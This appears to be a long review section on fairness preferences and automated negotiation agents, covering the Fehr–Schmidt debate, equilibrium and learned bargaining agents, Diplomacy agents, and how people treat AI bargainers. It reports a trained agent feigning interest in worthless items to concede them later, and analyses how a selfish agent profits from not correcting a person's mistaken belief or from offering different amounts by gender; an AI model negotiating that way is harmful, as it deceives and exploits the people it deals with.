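The strongest public criticism of the model began with Shaked's pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005), which attacked the quality of Fehr and Schmidt's arguments. Shaked sent it to more than 300 game theorists. According to Fehr and Schmidt, he made three main charges, and he and his later co-author Ken Binmore dropped two of them, one about a mathematical proposition and the other about the model's predictions for competitive markets.

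Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that experimental economists should be more careful. They argued that ultimatum experiments do not establish the distribution of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt took from them. They also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in three later papers on employment contracts. In these papers, 60% of people had an α and β of zero, and 40% had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6.

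Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never claimed to have found the only distribution that fits the data, and had called their 1999 comparison a crude first test. They said they had simplified the distribution because solving the contract games with four types of people would have been very laborious, and that they had used the same simplified version in all three papers. They also rejected Binmore and Shaked's preferred explanation, that the way a game is presented triggers one of the social norms people bring into the laboratory. They argued that this could explain any result after the fact without a theory of which norm applies when. Eckel and Gintis (2010) defended inequity aversion with evidence from other experiments. In a rejoinder under their original title, Binmore and Shaked maintained that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

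The disagreement is partly about what a model is for. In one of the contract experiments, employers could offer a trust contract, with a generous wage paid in advance in the hope that the worker would make an effort, or a bonus contract, with a voluntary bonus promised for afterwards. For bonus contracts, Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted an average wage of 15.0, which matched the result, and an average effort of 5.4, close to the actual 5.2. But it predicted an average bonus of 6.2, and employers paid 10.4. Many employers paid bonuses that were neither zero nor large enough to equalise payoffs, and some were inconsistent from one round to the next. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this, but emphasise that their model predicts that bonus contracts will outperform trust contracts whatever the distribution of α and β. That prediction was correct, and criticism of the model's numerical predictions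 does not affect it.

In the ultimatum game, however, the distribution does matter. Under the 1999 version, a self-interested proposer does best by offering a third of the sum. Under the simplified version, 60% of responders accept anything and the rest accept only offers of 40% or more, so offering almost nothing and offering 40% both earn the proposer about 60% of the sum on average. The same formula therefore supports either a generous offer or an insulting one, depending on which distribution a designer chooses. Anyone who uses it to set actual offers needs to measure α among the people the agent will deal with, in the same kind of negotiation.

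## What happens when payoff-maximising agents negotiate?

An agent that follows the subgame-perfect equilibrium of a bargaining game treats everyone as if their α and β were zero, so it demands as much as a purely self-interested person would give up. Sarit Kraus, Kobi Gal, Raz Lin and other computer scientists built agents like this and had them bargain with people, usually to see whether a more elaborate agent could do better. Kraus's survey of the results, *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), reports that none of the equilibrium agents succeeded with people when the parties had to settle several issues at once.

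### Equilibrium agents against people

The first of these agents negotiated in a simulated crisis in which Canada and Spain dispute fishing rights. The two sides could exchange messages, take actions during the talks and break them off. In preliminary experiments, people became frustrated with the agent and the talks often ended without a deal. Kraus blames this mainly on the agent's inflexibility. The equilibrium agreement stayed the same over time, so the agent never moved from it, whereas people usually open by asking for more than they hope to get and then come down. She gives no scores or failure rates for these trials. The trials also don't show whether people disliked the terms or the refusal to haggle. An agent that opened with a fair offer and never moved might have annoyed them too.

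The researchers then let the agent open with an exaggerated demand and settle for somewhat less than its equilibrium share. The modified agent outscored people in both roles, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. The two sides' combined score was also higher than when two people negotiated, because the agent proposed only Pareto-optimal deals, meaning neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

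For two later scenarios, a tobacco treaty and a job offer, the researchers only calculated the equilibrium. It would have left the other side with much less than people got from each other, so the researchers concluded that people would refuse it. That conclusion is reasonable, but they did not test it on people.

In *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games*, Peled, Gal and Kraus (2011) had 228 computing students play a game on a board of coloured squares. A player earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, gives up a chip of the matching colour for each square crossed, and gets 5 points for each chip left over. Each player lacks one or two chips that the other has, so both can gain from a swap. Each player first chooses whether to reveal which of two possible squares is their goal. One player then proposes a swap. The other can refuse and make a counter-proposal.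 If that fails too, the game ends without a deal.

The counter-proposal is in effect an ultimatum game. When the equilibrium agent made the counter-proposal, it offered a swap that would have gained the person 25 points on average and the agent 215, and people refused most of these offers. When the agent made the first proposal, it offered the person 219 points and kept 20, and people usually accepted.

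The two offers follow from the same reasoning, which Peled, Gal and Kraus (2014) set out formally in *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games*. As in the ultimatum game, whoever proposes last expects to take almost everything. The first proposer therefore has to offer the other player as much as that player would get by refusing and proposing last.

The agent lost points in both rounds as a result. When its first offer was accepted, the agent got about 20 points, while people who proposed first to another person averaged 87. Those people offered the other player only 96 points on average, and nearly three-quarters of their games ended in a deal, so the agent didn't need to offer 219. In the other round, it demanded too much when people could punish it for doing so. Kraus reports that people outscored the equilibrium agents across the whole game.

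People also failed to reach a deal with each other in 27% of their games, compared with 2% when one side was an agent trained to predict which offers people would accept. But only 22 games were between people, so 27% is about six games. The students also received the same course credit whatever they scored, so refusing an offer lost them points but no money. That makes their refusals weaker evidence than those in ultimatum games with real stakes.

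### Where equilibrium agents did well

*Human computer negotiation in a three player market setting* studies a game in which two service providers compete to sign a contract with one customer. It draws on more than 500 participants in the United States, Israel and China, with two people playing alongside one agent. Kraus reports that an equilibrium agent playing the customer outscored human customers in all three countries. The agent asked the providers for significantly more than human customers did, and people accepted the kind of unfair offer that they had refused in the revelation games.

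Kraus suggests that competition between the providers made these demands more acceptable, which fits Fehr and Schmidt's account of competitive markets. She adds that the agent could make several offers during this game, but had only one chance in the last round of a revelation game.

The equilibrium agent did worse than people in the provider role because it relied on customers to reach their goal whenever they had the chips to do so, and some human customers failed to by mistake. An agent that cared about fairness could have made the same wrong assumption about customers.

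In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) found that an equilibrium agent did well without competition. Two colleagues choose one of seven cities for a company retreat, and each knows the other's ranking of the cities. They take turns to propose a city, and a refused city drops out. If they refuse six, they get the seventh. Of 150 people recruited through computer science programmes, 100 negotiated with each other and 50 with the agent, using ten different pairs of rankings. For seven of the ten pairs of rankings, the agent got a city that was on average 0.3 to 1.1 places higher in its ranking than people got in the same role. The other three showed no significant difference.

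Under these rules, self-interest leads to a compromise. Each side can refuse three cities, so neither has to accept one of its bottom three, and the equilibrium result is in the upper part of both rankings. In eight of the ten cases, most pairs of people reached that result by themselves. The rules also prevented anyone from walking away, because the last city won automatically. People lost only time by refusing the agent's poor early offers, and talks with it took 4.7 offers on average, compared with 2.2 between people.

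These results differ from those of the revelation games largely because the rules differ. If one side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, the equilibrium gives that side nearly everything, and people reject such offers. The equilibrium is close to what people would choose when both sides can veto the same number of outcomes. A designer can check which kind of rule applies before building the agent.

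### Agents trained to earn points

Later agents learned to bargain from examples instead of calculating an equilibrium. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. The full set was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently and saw only their own values. If they did not agree, both got nothing. Across 5,808 conversations, people agreed 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average.

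The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the conversations, but it compromised too readily. They then tried to improve it in two ways. In payoff training, the network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator, and the training made messages that led to a high score more likely. In planning, the agent drafted ten candidates before each message, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each candidate, and sent the one with the highest average score.

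They tested all the versions on people who thought they were talking to another person.

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Failed talks | Agent's score per deal | Person's score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 23.5% | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Payoff training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 32.7% | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 27.9% | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Payoff training and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 42.8% | 8.0 | 7.1 |

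Lewis and colleagues emphasise that the last agent outscored its human partners, but it earned slightly less than the imitator did. Its deals were much better, at 8.0 points against the imitator's 6.2, but failed talks cancelled out the gain. Payoff training reduced the agent's own score both with and without planning. It also reduced the two sides' combined score, from 10.5 with the imitator to 8.8 with the last agent. These differences are fairly small, and the scores come without margins of error.

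The agent had learned by negotiating with an imitator that behaved differently from people. Against the imitator, the version with both improvements scored 8.3 to the imitator's 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. One of its tactics was to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the imitator than on people, many of whom preferred getting nothing to giving in. An agent that trains only against a compliant partner can't learn how much it loses when a partner refuses.

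Not every failed talk was a protest, because a conversation also counted as failed if the two sides recorded different deals. About a fifth of the talks between people failed too. When collecting the original conversations, the researchers paid 15 cents for each one and a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. At rates like these, walking away from a poor deal costs a person almost nothing.

### People and agents trading chips

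In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents play the same game separately, rather than with each other as in the experiments above. The game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player privately values every other colour at between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip. Each player makes three proposals, such as trading six red chips for eight green, and the other two accept or refuse without seeing each other's answer. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. A player earns the increase in the value of her chips, which Qian and colleagues call surplus.

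The 216 participants formed 72 groups, and each group played two games. Each participant received $4 plus their surplus from one of the games, for an average of $12.24, so they had a reason to care about the result. The researchers then replayed the same 144 starting positions with groups of agents.

The Bayesian agents are purpose-built programs that maximise their own payoff. Each one assigns a probability to each set of values that the other players might have. For every swap it could propose, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that at least one other player would also gain, and it proposes the swap with the highest result. It accepts any swap that gives it a gain, and assumes that the others do the same. After each round of answers, it rules out the values that would have led to different answers.

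The researchers compared each group's result with the largest total surplus that any reallocation of the chips could produce without leaving a player worse off than at the start. Players who don't know each other's values can't be expected to reach this total.

| Colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Three | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
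| Four | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The Bayesian agents had the highest surplus in every version, although their lead over people was not statistically significant with two colours. This is evidence against the simple claim that self-interested agents do badly, because three agents that cared only about their own payoff produced more for the group than three people did. The language models that played, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from May 2024 and had simple instructions. Far more capable models have since replaced them.

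One reason is that the total gain depends on which chips change hands, while the terms of a swap only affect how that gain is divided. Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20, another values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. If the first player gives up ten blue chips for ten green, she gains $3 and the other player gains $4. If she gets only five green chips, she gains $0.50 and the other player gains $6.50. The total is $7 either way, so a tough proposer doesn't reduce the group's gain as long as someone accepts. The percentages for the groups don't measure how evenly the gains were shared, so they can't establish whether people would have found the results fair.

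The proposals themselves differed considerably, as the averages for the three-colour game show.

| Average per proposal | People | GPT-4o | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's gain, accepted proposals | $1.21 | $0.44 | $3.17 |
| Proposer's gain, proposals not accepted | $1.83 | $0.35 | $3.39 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, accepted | 1.04 | 1.77 | 0.94 |
| Chips offered per chip requested, not accepted | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

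The trades people accepted were close to one chip for one, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a fairness norm. One-for-one trading could also be a rule of thumb, because players could see how many chips changed hands but not what they were worth to the other side. In the survey afterwards, players mentioned maximising profit in 112 descriptions of their strategy and collaboration in 56. GPT-4o made concessions that other copies of it readily accepted.

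The Bayesian agents' proposals often failed because the other agents would have lost money on the swap or did not have the chips. Fairness played no part, since the agents refusing were also Bayesian agents, which accept any gain, however small. The proposer learned more about the others' values from these refusals and could make a better proposal next time.

No group mixed people with agents, so the study does not show how people would have responded to these proposals. They might accept more of them than ultimatum experiments suggest, because the screen showed each player how a swap would change the value of her own chips but not what the proposer would gain. A person could therefore agree to a very uneven swap without knowing it.

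If people did refuse profitable swaps because they disliked the terms, the agent would misjudge how much they value their chips. Suppose a person would gain $0.50 from a swap but refuses because she would be giving ten chips for five. The agent would conclude that the swap would have been a loss for her, rule out her true valuations, and base its later proposals on incorrect ones.

The Bayesian agents had advantages besides their self-interest. They were designed for this game and calculated the expected value of every possible swap. People sometimes turned down profitable swaps and did not get a better one later. A fairer test of self-interest would compare two agents with the same ability to calculate, one of which also gave weight to the other players' gains.

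### Satisfaction, trust and later deals

People's satisfaction with a negotiation may not match how good a price they got. In the survey by Qian and colleagues, people rated their satisfaction with their results at 6.7 out of 10 with two colours, 7.1 with three and 7.5 with four. These differences were not significant, but satisfaction did not fall when the share of the possible surplus fell from 60% to 54%. Players could not know how much they had missed. They had all traded with other people, so the ratings do not show whether they would have been less satisfied with an agent.

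Lewis and colleagues report that their agent with payoff training and planning sometimes frustrated people by agreeing to a deal at the start of a message and then making a counter-offer. It also learned to pretend to want items that were worthless to it so that it could concede them later. In one conversation, the agent demanded four books that it had no use for, then let the person have them and got all 10 of its possible points. The person got 6 and had no reason to suspect anything. Both sides appear to have done well from the scores, but the person might not want to negotiate with the agent again if they found out that it had never wanted the books.

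An agent's own score also does not measure how well the other side does. Kraus describes NegoChat, an agent that negotiates one issue at a time in a chat window. It scored higher and reached deals faster than the agent it was based on, but people did better against the older agent. In the revelation games, the agent trained to predict people's answers also improved its own results, but Peled and colleagues found that people scored higher against it than against other people. People therefore had a better reason to negotiate again with this agent than with NegoChat.

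A failed talk loses an agent more points if the other person never negotiates with it again. If each person leaves for good after the first failed talk, an agent that closes a share p of its talks will reach p/(1 − p) deals with each person on average. With the results from Lewis and colleagues, the imitator would earn the most in total, about 20 points from 3.3 deals. The planning agent, which does best in a single talk, would earn 18 points from 2.6 deals, and the agent with both improvements would earn 11 points from 1.3 deals. Real people are probably more forgiving, and the experiment did not test whether they would return.

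Kraus reports a more direct test of trust, in a version of the coloured-squares game with many rounds and no binding agreements. Players first agree on a swap, then each decides how many of the promised chips to send. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody keeps an agreement. In preliminary experiments with people, agents that followed the equilibrium strategy usually failed to reach their goal and scored poorly. This was probably because people stopped sending chips to a partner that had broken its promises, although Kraus does not report how often this happened.

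## Is it enough for a selfish agent to predict what people will accept?

The equilibrium agents that did badly with people were selfish, but they also wrongly expected people to take any deal that left them slightly better off. The Bayesian traders assumed the same of each other, and the agent that Lewis and colleagues trained had practised on a partner that gave in too easily. A critic of social preferences can argue that these agents only needed better forecasts. A selfish agent loses money when people refuse its offers, so if it could predict refusals, it would make offers people accept.

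A selfish agent that predicts what people will accept uses fairness as a strategy. It offers a good share only when a smaller one would earn it less. An agent with strong enough social preferences values fairness itself, so it will give up some payoff for a fair result even if nobody can make it do so.

Researchers explain human proposers' offers in the same two ways. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* treats strategy as a straightforward explanation of generous offers, and the brain-imaging study *Strategic Motives Drive Proposers to Offer Fairly in Ultimatum Games* also favours this explanation.

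### How a selfish agent comes to offer 40%

Suppose the chance that people accept an offer rises steadily from zero, when they are offered nothing, to 100%, when they are offered 40% of the sum. These rates are invented but not far from real ones. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, responders reject offers of 20% or less more than half the time.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's share if accepted | Proposer's expected share |
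|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 75% | 70% | 52.5% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

People accept an offer of 10% a quarter of the time, so it earns the proposer 90% × 0.25 = 22.5% of the sum on average. They always accept an offer of 40%, which earns the proposer 60%. A selfish agent that knows these rates offers 40%, about the same as the average person, and has no reason to offer more.

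A selfish agent's offer depends entirely on how willing people are to refuse. If people became certain to accept 20%, the agent would offer 20% and keep the rest. Among the Tsimané, who refused no offers, it would probably offer very little.

If the responder loses the right to refuse, the game becomes a dictator game. Every offer goes through, so the agent loses by giving anything away and offers nothing, even though its forecast is still perfectly accurate.

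A strongly inequity-averse agent, with a β above 0.5, gives half in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. But an agent with a β of 0.3 acts exactly like the selfish agent, giving nothing in the dictator game and, with the acceptance rates above, offering 40% in the ultimatum game. A weak social preference may therefore not change what an agent does.

### Why self-play hides the problem

The selfish agent needs accurate acceptance rates, and it can't get them from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Self-play works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess and Go. In a balanced game of this kind, self-play can find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, so the agent doesn't need to learn how people play.

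When a selfish agent trains against copies of itself in the ultimatum game, the responder gets $1 by accepting a $1 offer and nothing by refusing, so it learns to accept. The proposer then learns to offer $1 instead of $4, because both offers are accepted and the smaller one leaves it with more. Soon every game ends in a deal, and the designer can't tell from the results that people would refuse most of these offers.

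*LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) reports an experiment in which a proposer and a responder first learned from their own payoffs. The proposer settled on an unfair split, and the responder accepted anything. The researchers then trained a different responder on examples of human-like behaviour written by a language model. This responder refused offers below 20%, and the proposer learned to offer $2 out of $10. The proposer was still selfish and offered only what it had to. Many real people would demand more than the simulated responder did, so the proposer's offer would often fail in practice.

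The board game Diplomacy provided a larger test. Seven players compete for territory and need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, they cannot send messages and can cooperate only through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) found that an agent trained on human games learned to support other players' moves, but that this cooperation appeared to deteriorate after further training through self-play.

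Two years later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely in self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, averaging 78% after an adjustment for luck. In the seven-player game, DORA did well among copies of itself but below average among agents that played more like people. Equal players would score 14.3% each, but one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

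This was mainly a failure of coordination. An attack in Diplomacy often depends on an ally giving a matching support order, so players who follow different conventions can't help each other even if they want to. Two DORAs trained separately from different random starting points also did badly against each other. Training an agent against copies of itself causes a similar problem in the ultimatum game, but there it is because people refuse deals that the copies accept.

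### Training that stays close to human play

Starting from human games and then switching to self-play does not solve the problem. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that agents trained this way did not end up modelling people well. It instead introduced a method that keeps human play in the calculation throughout. Each player maximises

expected score − λ × D

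D measures how far the player's choices are from those of a network trained to imitate people (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of choice probabilities). As the penalty weight λ increases, the player shifts from mostly pursuing its own score to behaving like the imitator.

The formula makes the probability of each action proportional to its probability in human play times e^(payoff/λ). Suppose people refuse a $1 offer three times out of four. With a λ of 10, the formula predicts that they accept 27% of the time, close to the true 25%. With a λ of 1 it predicts 48%, and with a λ of 0.2 it predicts 98%, which is close to the behavior of the compliant responder that self-play produces. A designer using this method for bargaining would have to keep λ high when predicting people, because using a low λ amounts to assuming that their refusals are mistakes they would mostly avoid.

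Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used an extended version of the method to train an agent called Diplodocus. The agent modelled the other players with λ values ranging from low to high, but used a very low λ for its own moves after the first turn. It therefore expected fairly human behaviour from others and chose its own moves almost entirely for its own score.

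The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament against 62 people, with one agent and six people in each game. One version averaged 27% and ranked first among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose one of the Diplodocus agents, which were selfish but had a better model of people than DORA, as the player they would most like to cooperate with.

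The next agent, Cicero, played the full game with messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it in 40 online games in 2022, where its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. To plan a message, Cicero considered the moves the other player was likely to make and picked the one that was best for Cicero. Its messages were largely honest because they reflected the moves it intended to make at the time.

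Diplomacy suits the critic's argument because players can see the board, refuse an alliance, attack an ally who has cheated them, and face the same opponents every turn. An agent that treats them badly usually does worse in that game as a result.

Language models are a partial exception to this history, because they learn from human writing before any self-play begins. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5, already an old model, play the game of books, hats and balls against itself. After each round of 500 games, they trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. When they rewarded it only for its own points, its average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. It improved largely by following the rules and reaching valid deals, and does not appear to have learned bargaining tactics.

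Even so, the trained model reached deals with copies of itself in 96.4% of games but with people in only 76.5%, partly because people made mistakes. When the researchers rewarded GPT-3.5 for both sides' combined points, it reached deals in 91.0% of games with copies and 64.0% with people, a wider gap. An agent that values the other side's gains still has to learn how people negotiate.

### Training against partners who refuse

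In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the critic's argument by varying both the agent's goal and its training partner. They used the same game and data as Lewis and colleagues. Most of the conversations in that data end in a deal, so a network that imitates them rarely holds out for a better one. In one example, the imitating network accepted a deal that gave it 0 points and the selfish agent 8.

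The researchers trained two agents against this imitator. One maximised its own points, and the other had a Fehr–Schmidt utility with α and β both set to 0.75. They used these two agents as training partners for four more, so each goal had three versions, one trained with the imitator, one with a selfish partner and one with a fair partner. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got nothing. Each of the six agents then negotiated with about 100 people.

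| Agent's goal | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner failed to reach a deal about half as often as the one trained with the imitator, and people earned almost 1.5 points more with it. It was still selfish, but it had learned from its stubborn partner that insisting on its demands could leave it with nothing. A selfish agent trained with a fair partner did not learn this, probably because fair partners conceded too much.

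The agent also learned to look for deals that suited both sides. In one conversation, the person valued only the one book, at 10 points. The agent proposed to take the ball and two of the three hats, which gave it 7 points and the person all 10. The agent gave up only 2 points by leaving the book, and a selfish agent has good reason to make such a concession if it gets a deal in return.

Chawla and colleagues call this agent the best of the six, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that its training helped. The agents' own points did not differ significantly. The three fair agents did about as well as this one whichever partner they had trained with, so a fair goal worked nearly as well as a good training partner. Selfish agents averaged 6.79 points per deal, compared with 6.28 for fair ones, but lost this advantage through failed talks.

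People liked the fair agents more and were more satisfied with them. The selfish agent trained with a selfish partner came close to the fair agents' ratings but did not clearly exceed them, even though people earned the most points with it, so people may have cared about more than points. That agent had learned about deadlock from another program, which is different from learning what people find unfair. The researchers tried to train an agent with various partners so that it could adapt to each one, but the training was unstable.

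### When better forecasts make people worse off

Accurately predicting what people will accept makes a selfish agent fairer only if unfairness reduces its own payoff. Unfairness has no such effect in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the split, or when an agent assigns shifts to workers who cannot turn them down. Learning more about what the workers want would help the agent only if their dissatisfaction eventually reduced its payoff.

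People who can refuse an offer may not know how much they would give up by accepting it. Suppose the sum is $20 but the responder thinks it is $10. With the acceptance rates from the earlier example, the responder is certain to accept $4, which looks like 40%, so the selfish agent offers that and keeps $16. If the responder knew the real sum, the agent would do best to offer $8 and keep $12. The agent gains $4 from the responder's mistake, so it has a reason not to correct it. Players in the chip-trading game couldn't see the proposer's gain either.

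If someone is desperate for money today and will accept any offer of 10% or more, a selfish agent that knows this will offer her 10%. An agent that wrongly thinks everyone holds out for 40% would treat her better. Responders in north-east India accepted nearly every offer when a year's income was at stake, so an agent that predicts this would probably offer less in the deals that matter most.

Predicting what each person will accept can also lead an agent to treat people differently for reasons unrelated to the deal. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), a language model predicted acceptance rates in the ultimatum game that were close to those in human studies. It also predicted that men would accept $2 out of $10 from a woman 60% of the time, while women would accept the same offer from a man 20% of the time. A selfish agent with a woman's name would therefore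 expect to earn $4.80 from offering a man $2, while one with a man's name would expect $1.60 from offering a woman the same amount. Real people may not respond as the simulation predicts, but an agent that relied on it would have a reason to offer men and women different amounts.

A model of human behaviour can also help an agent change what people choose. Dezfouli (2020) describes artificial opponents designed to steer people towards particular choices. They succeeded in three tasks, one of which involved social decisions.

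Whether the parties will meet again also matters. Suppose a fair deal earns an agent 6 points and a deceptive one earns 8, but a person who discovers the deception never returns. If each fair deal leads to another with probability q, fair dealing earns 6/(1 − q) points in total on average. Deception earns more when q is below 25%. Above that, honesty earns more, but the agent can only take this into account if its model covers future deals as well as the person's next answer. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn and ignored their effect on longer relationships.

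Reputation can also lead selfish agents to treat strangers more fairly. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) notes that simulated populations playing the ultimatum game often end up offering and accepting almost nothing. Offers can rise when players know what responders have accepted before, because responders known to accept little can expect low offers and so have a reason to reject them. Reputation doesn't give an agent this incentive if it deals with each person only once and anonymously.

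### What this leaves for social preferences

A selfish agent that accurately predicts what people will accept can largely avoid losing its own payoff to refused offers or punishment. Accurate prediction also raises the group's total when the loss comes from failed talks. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, the two sides' combined score rose from 10.3 to 12.1 points when the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner instead of the imitator.

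Predicting what people will accept does not raise the group's total in a public goods game played once without punishment, because free-riding is still the selfish agent's best move. If the game has several rounds, the agent may contribute early on, because people give less when they see others free-riding, but it still keeps its money in the last round.

Predicting what people will accept doesn't directly help those who consider an outcome unfair but can't refuse it or don't know enough to object. Designers can sometimes address this by changing the rules rather than the agent's goal. If people have a veto, or can see the total being divided, the selfish agent has to offer more. But a veto is of little use to someone who needs the deal too much to refuse it. She will get a better offer only if the agent gives weight to her payoff or a rule sets a minimum.

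## Do people hold machines to the same standard of fairness as people?

Most of the acceptance rates available to a selfish agent come from people bargaining with other people. An agent that relies on them may misjudge how people respond to a machine. People might forgive a low offer from a program because a program has no ill intent, or they might resent it more than the same offer from a person.

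Early evidence suggested that people were more forgiving of machines. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people rejected unfair ultimatum offers from a computer less often than the same offers from a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes the explanation given at the time, that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer has no intentions. This fits the models in which responders punish unkindness and not just inequality. Who gets the rest of the money may also matter. If a computer offers $2 out of $10 and the other $8 goes to nobody, no person ends up with more than the responder, so even someone who strongly dislikes inequality has little reason to refuse.

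An agent that bargains for a person or a company is different, because someone chose to send it and someone collects the $8. People have also been less tolerant of machines in more recent research. Borthakur and colleagues reported in 2025 that people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, and felt worse after receiving them. They rejected high offers from the AI less often. Niszczota and Antoniou, who summarise these results, describe the machine proposers in both studies as unsophisticated, so more capable machines are unlikely to fully explain the change.

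### When ChatGPT decides for someone

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a machine that acts for a person who keeps the winnings. In a British online sample, 2,905 people played five two-player games in which an early version of ChatGPT could make one player's decisions. In some groups chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player chose. In most groups the other player made two decisions, one in case they faced the person and one in case they faced ChatGPT.

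Three of the games are new here. In the trust game, a sender with 5 units can pass 2 of them to a receiver, who gets three times that amount and can return any part of it. In the stag hunt, both players earn the most if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns the least. In the coordination game, each player names one of five planets, and both earn more if they name the same one.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
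|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Names the most common planet | 69% | 60% |

All the differences are statistically significant, but they vary in importance. Responders asked for only 0.05 units more from ChatGPT than from a person, which would rarely change the result of a negotiation. The differences in how much people trusted ChatGPT and how much they gave it were much larger. Each participant made decisions about both ChatGPT and a person, so the comparison itself may have prompted some of them to treat the two differently.

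People's caution was mostly unwarranted. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, made higher ultimatum offers than people did, and accepted lower ones. But participants received no feedback between games, so they could not learn this. Prior experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce this caution, and neither did having players first answer questions such as "fairness or efficiency?" so that ChatGPT could imitate their preferences.

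The effect disappeared when opponents did not know who had made the decision. They knew the other player might have delegated and expected many players to do so, but they behaved as if they were facing a person.

### Which splits people consider appropriate

People may behave differently towards machines because they expect machines to act differently, even if they hold them to the same standard of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou therefore measured the standard itself, using a method that Krupka and Weber published in 2013. Participants rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their group. The bonus rewards them for reporting what they think others find acceptable instead of their own opinion.

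A simple utility function explains how such a standard could affect behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou take it from earlier work on cooperation:

uᵢ = xᵢ − γᵢ(cᵢ − c*)² if cᵢ is below c*, and uᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

Here xᵢ is a person's own payoff, cᵢ is how much she gives, c* is how much the norm requires, and γᵢ is how much she minds falling short of it. Suppose a dictator with £10 faces a norm of giving £5 and has a γ of 0.25. She gives £3, because giving more would reduce her payoff by more than it would ease her discomfort. If people required more generosity from machines, c* would be higher for a machine than for a person.

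In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated the 11 ways of splitting £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. Half rated the splits as a person's decisions, and half as decisions a person had delegated to a language model. Both groups gave the even split the highest average rating, so c* was the same. But people rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when the language model made them, including the even split and every split that favoured the dictator.

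In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it is to reject each possible offer in an ultimatum game. One group judged a person rejecting a person's offer, a second judged a person rejecting a language model's offer, and a third judged a language model rejecting a person's offer. The table shows how much each rating changed when a language model took a person's place. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

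| Amount for the recipient or responder, out of 10 | Model makes this split as dictator | Person rejects this offer from a model | Model rejects this offer from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
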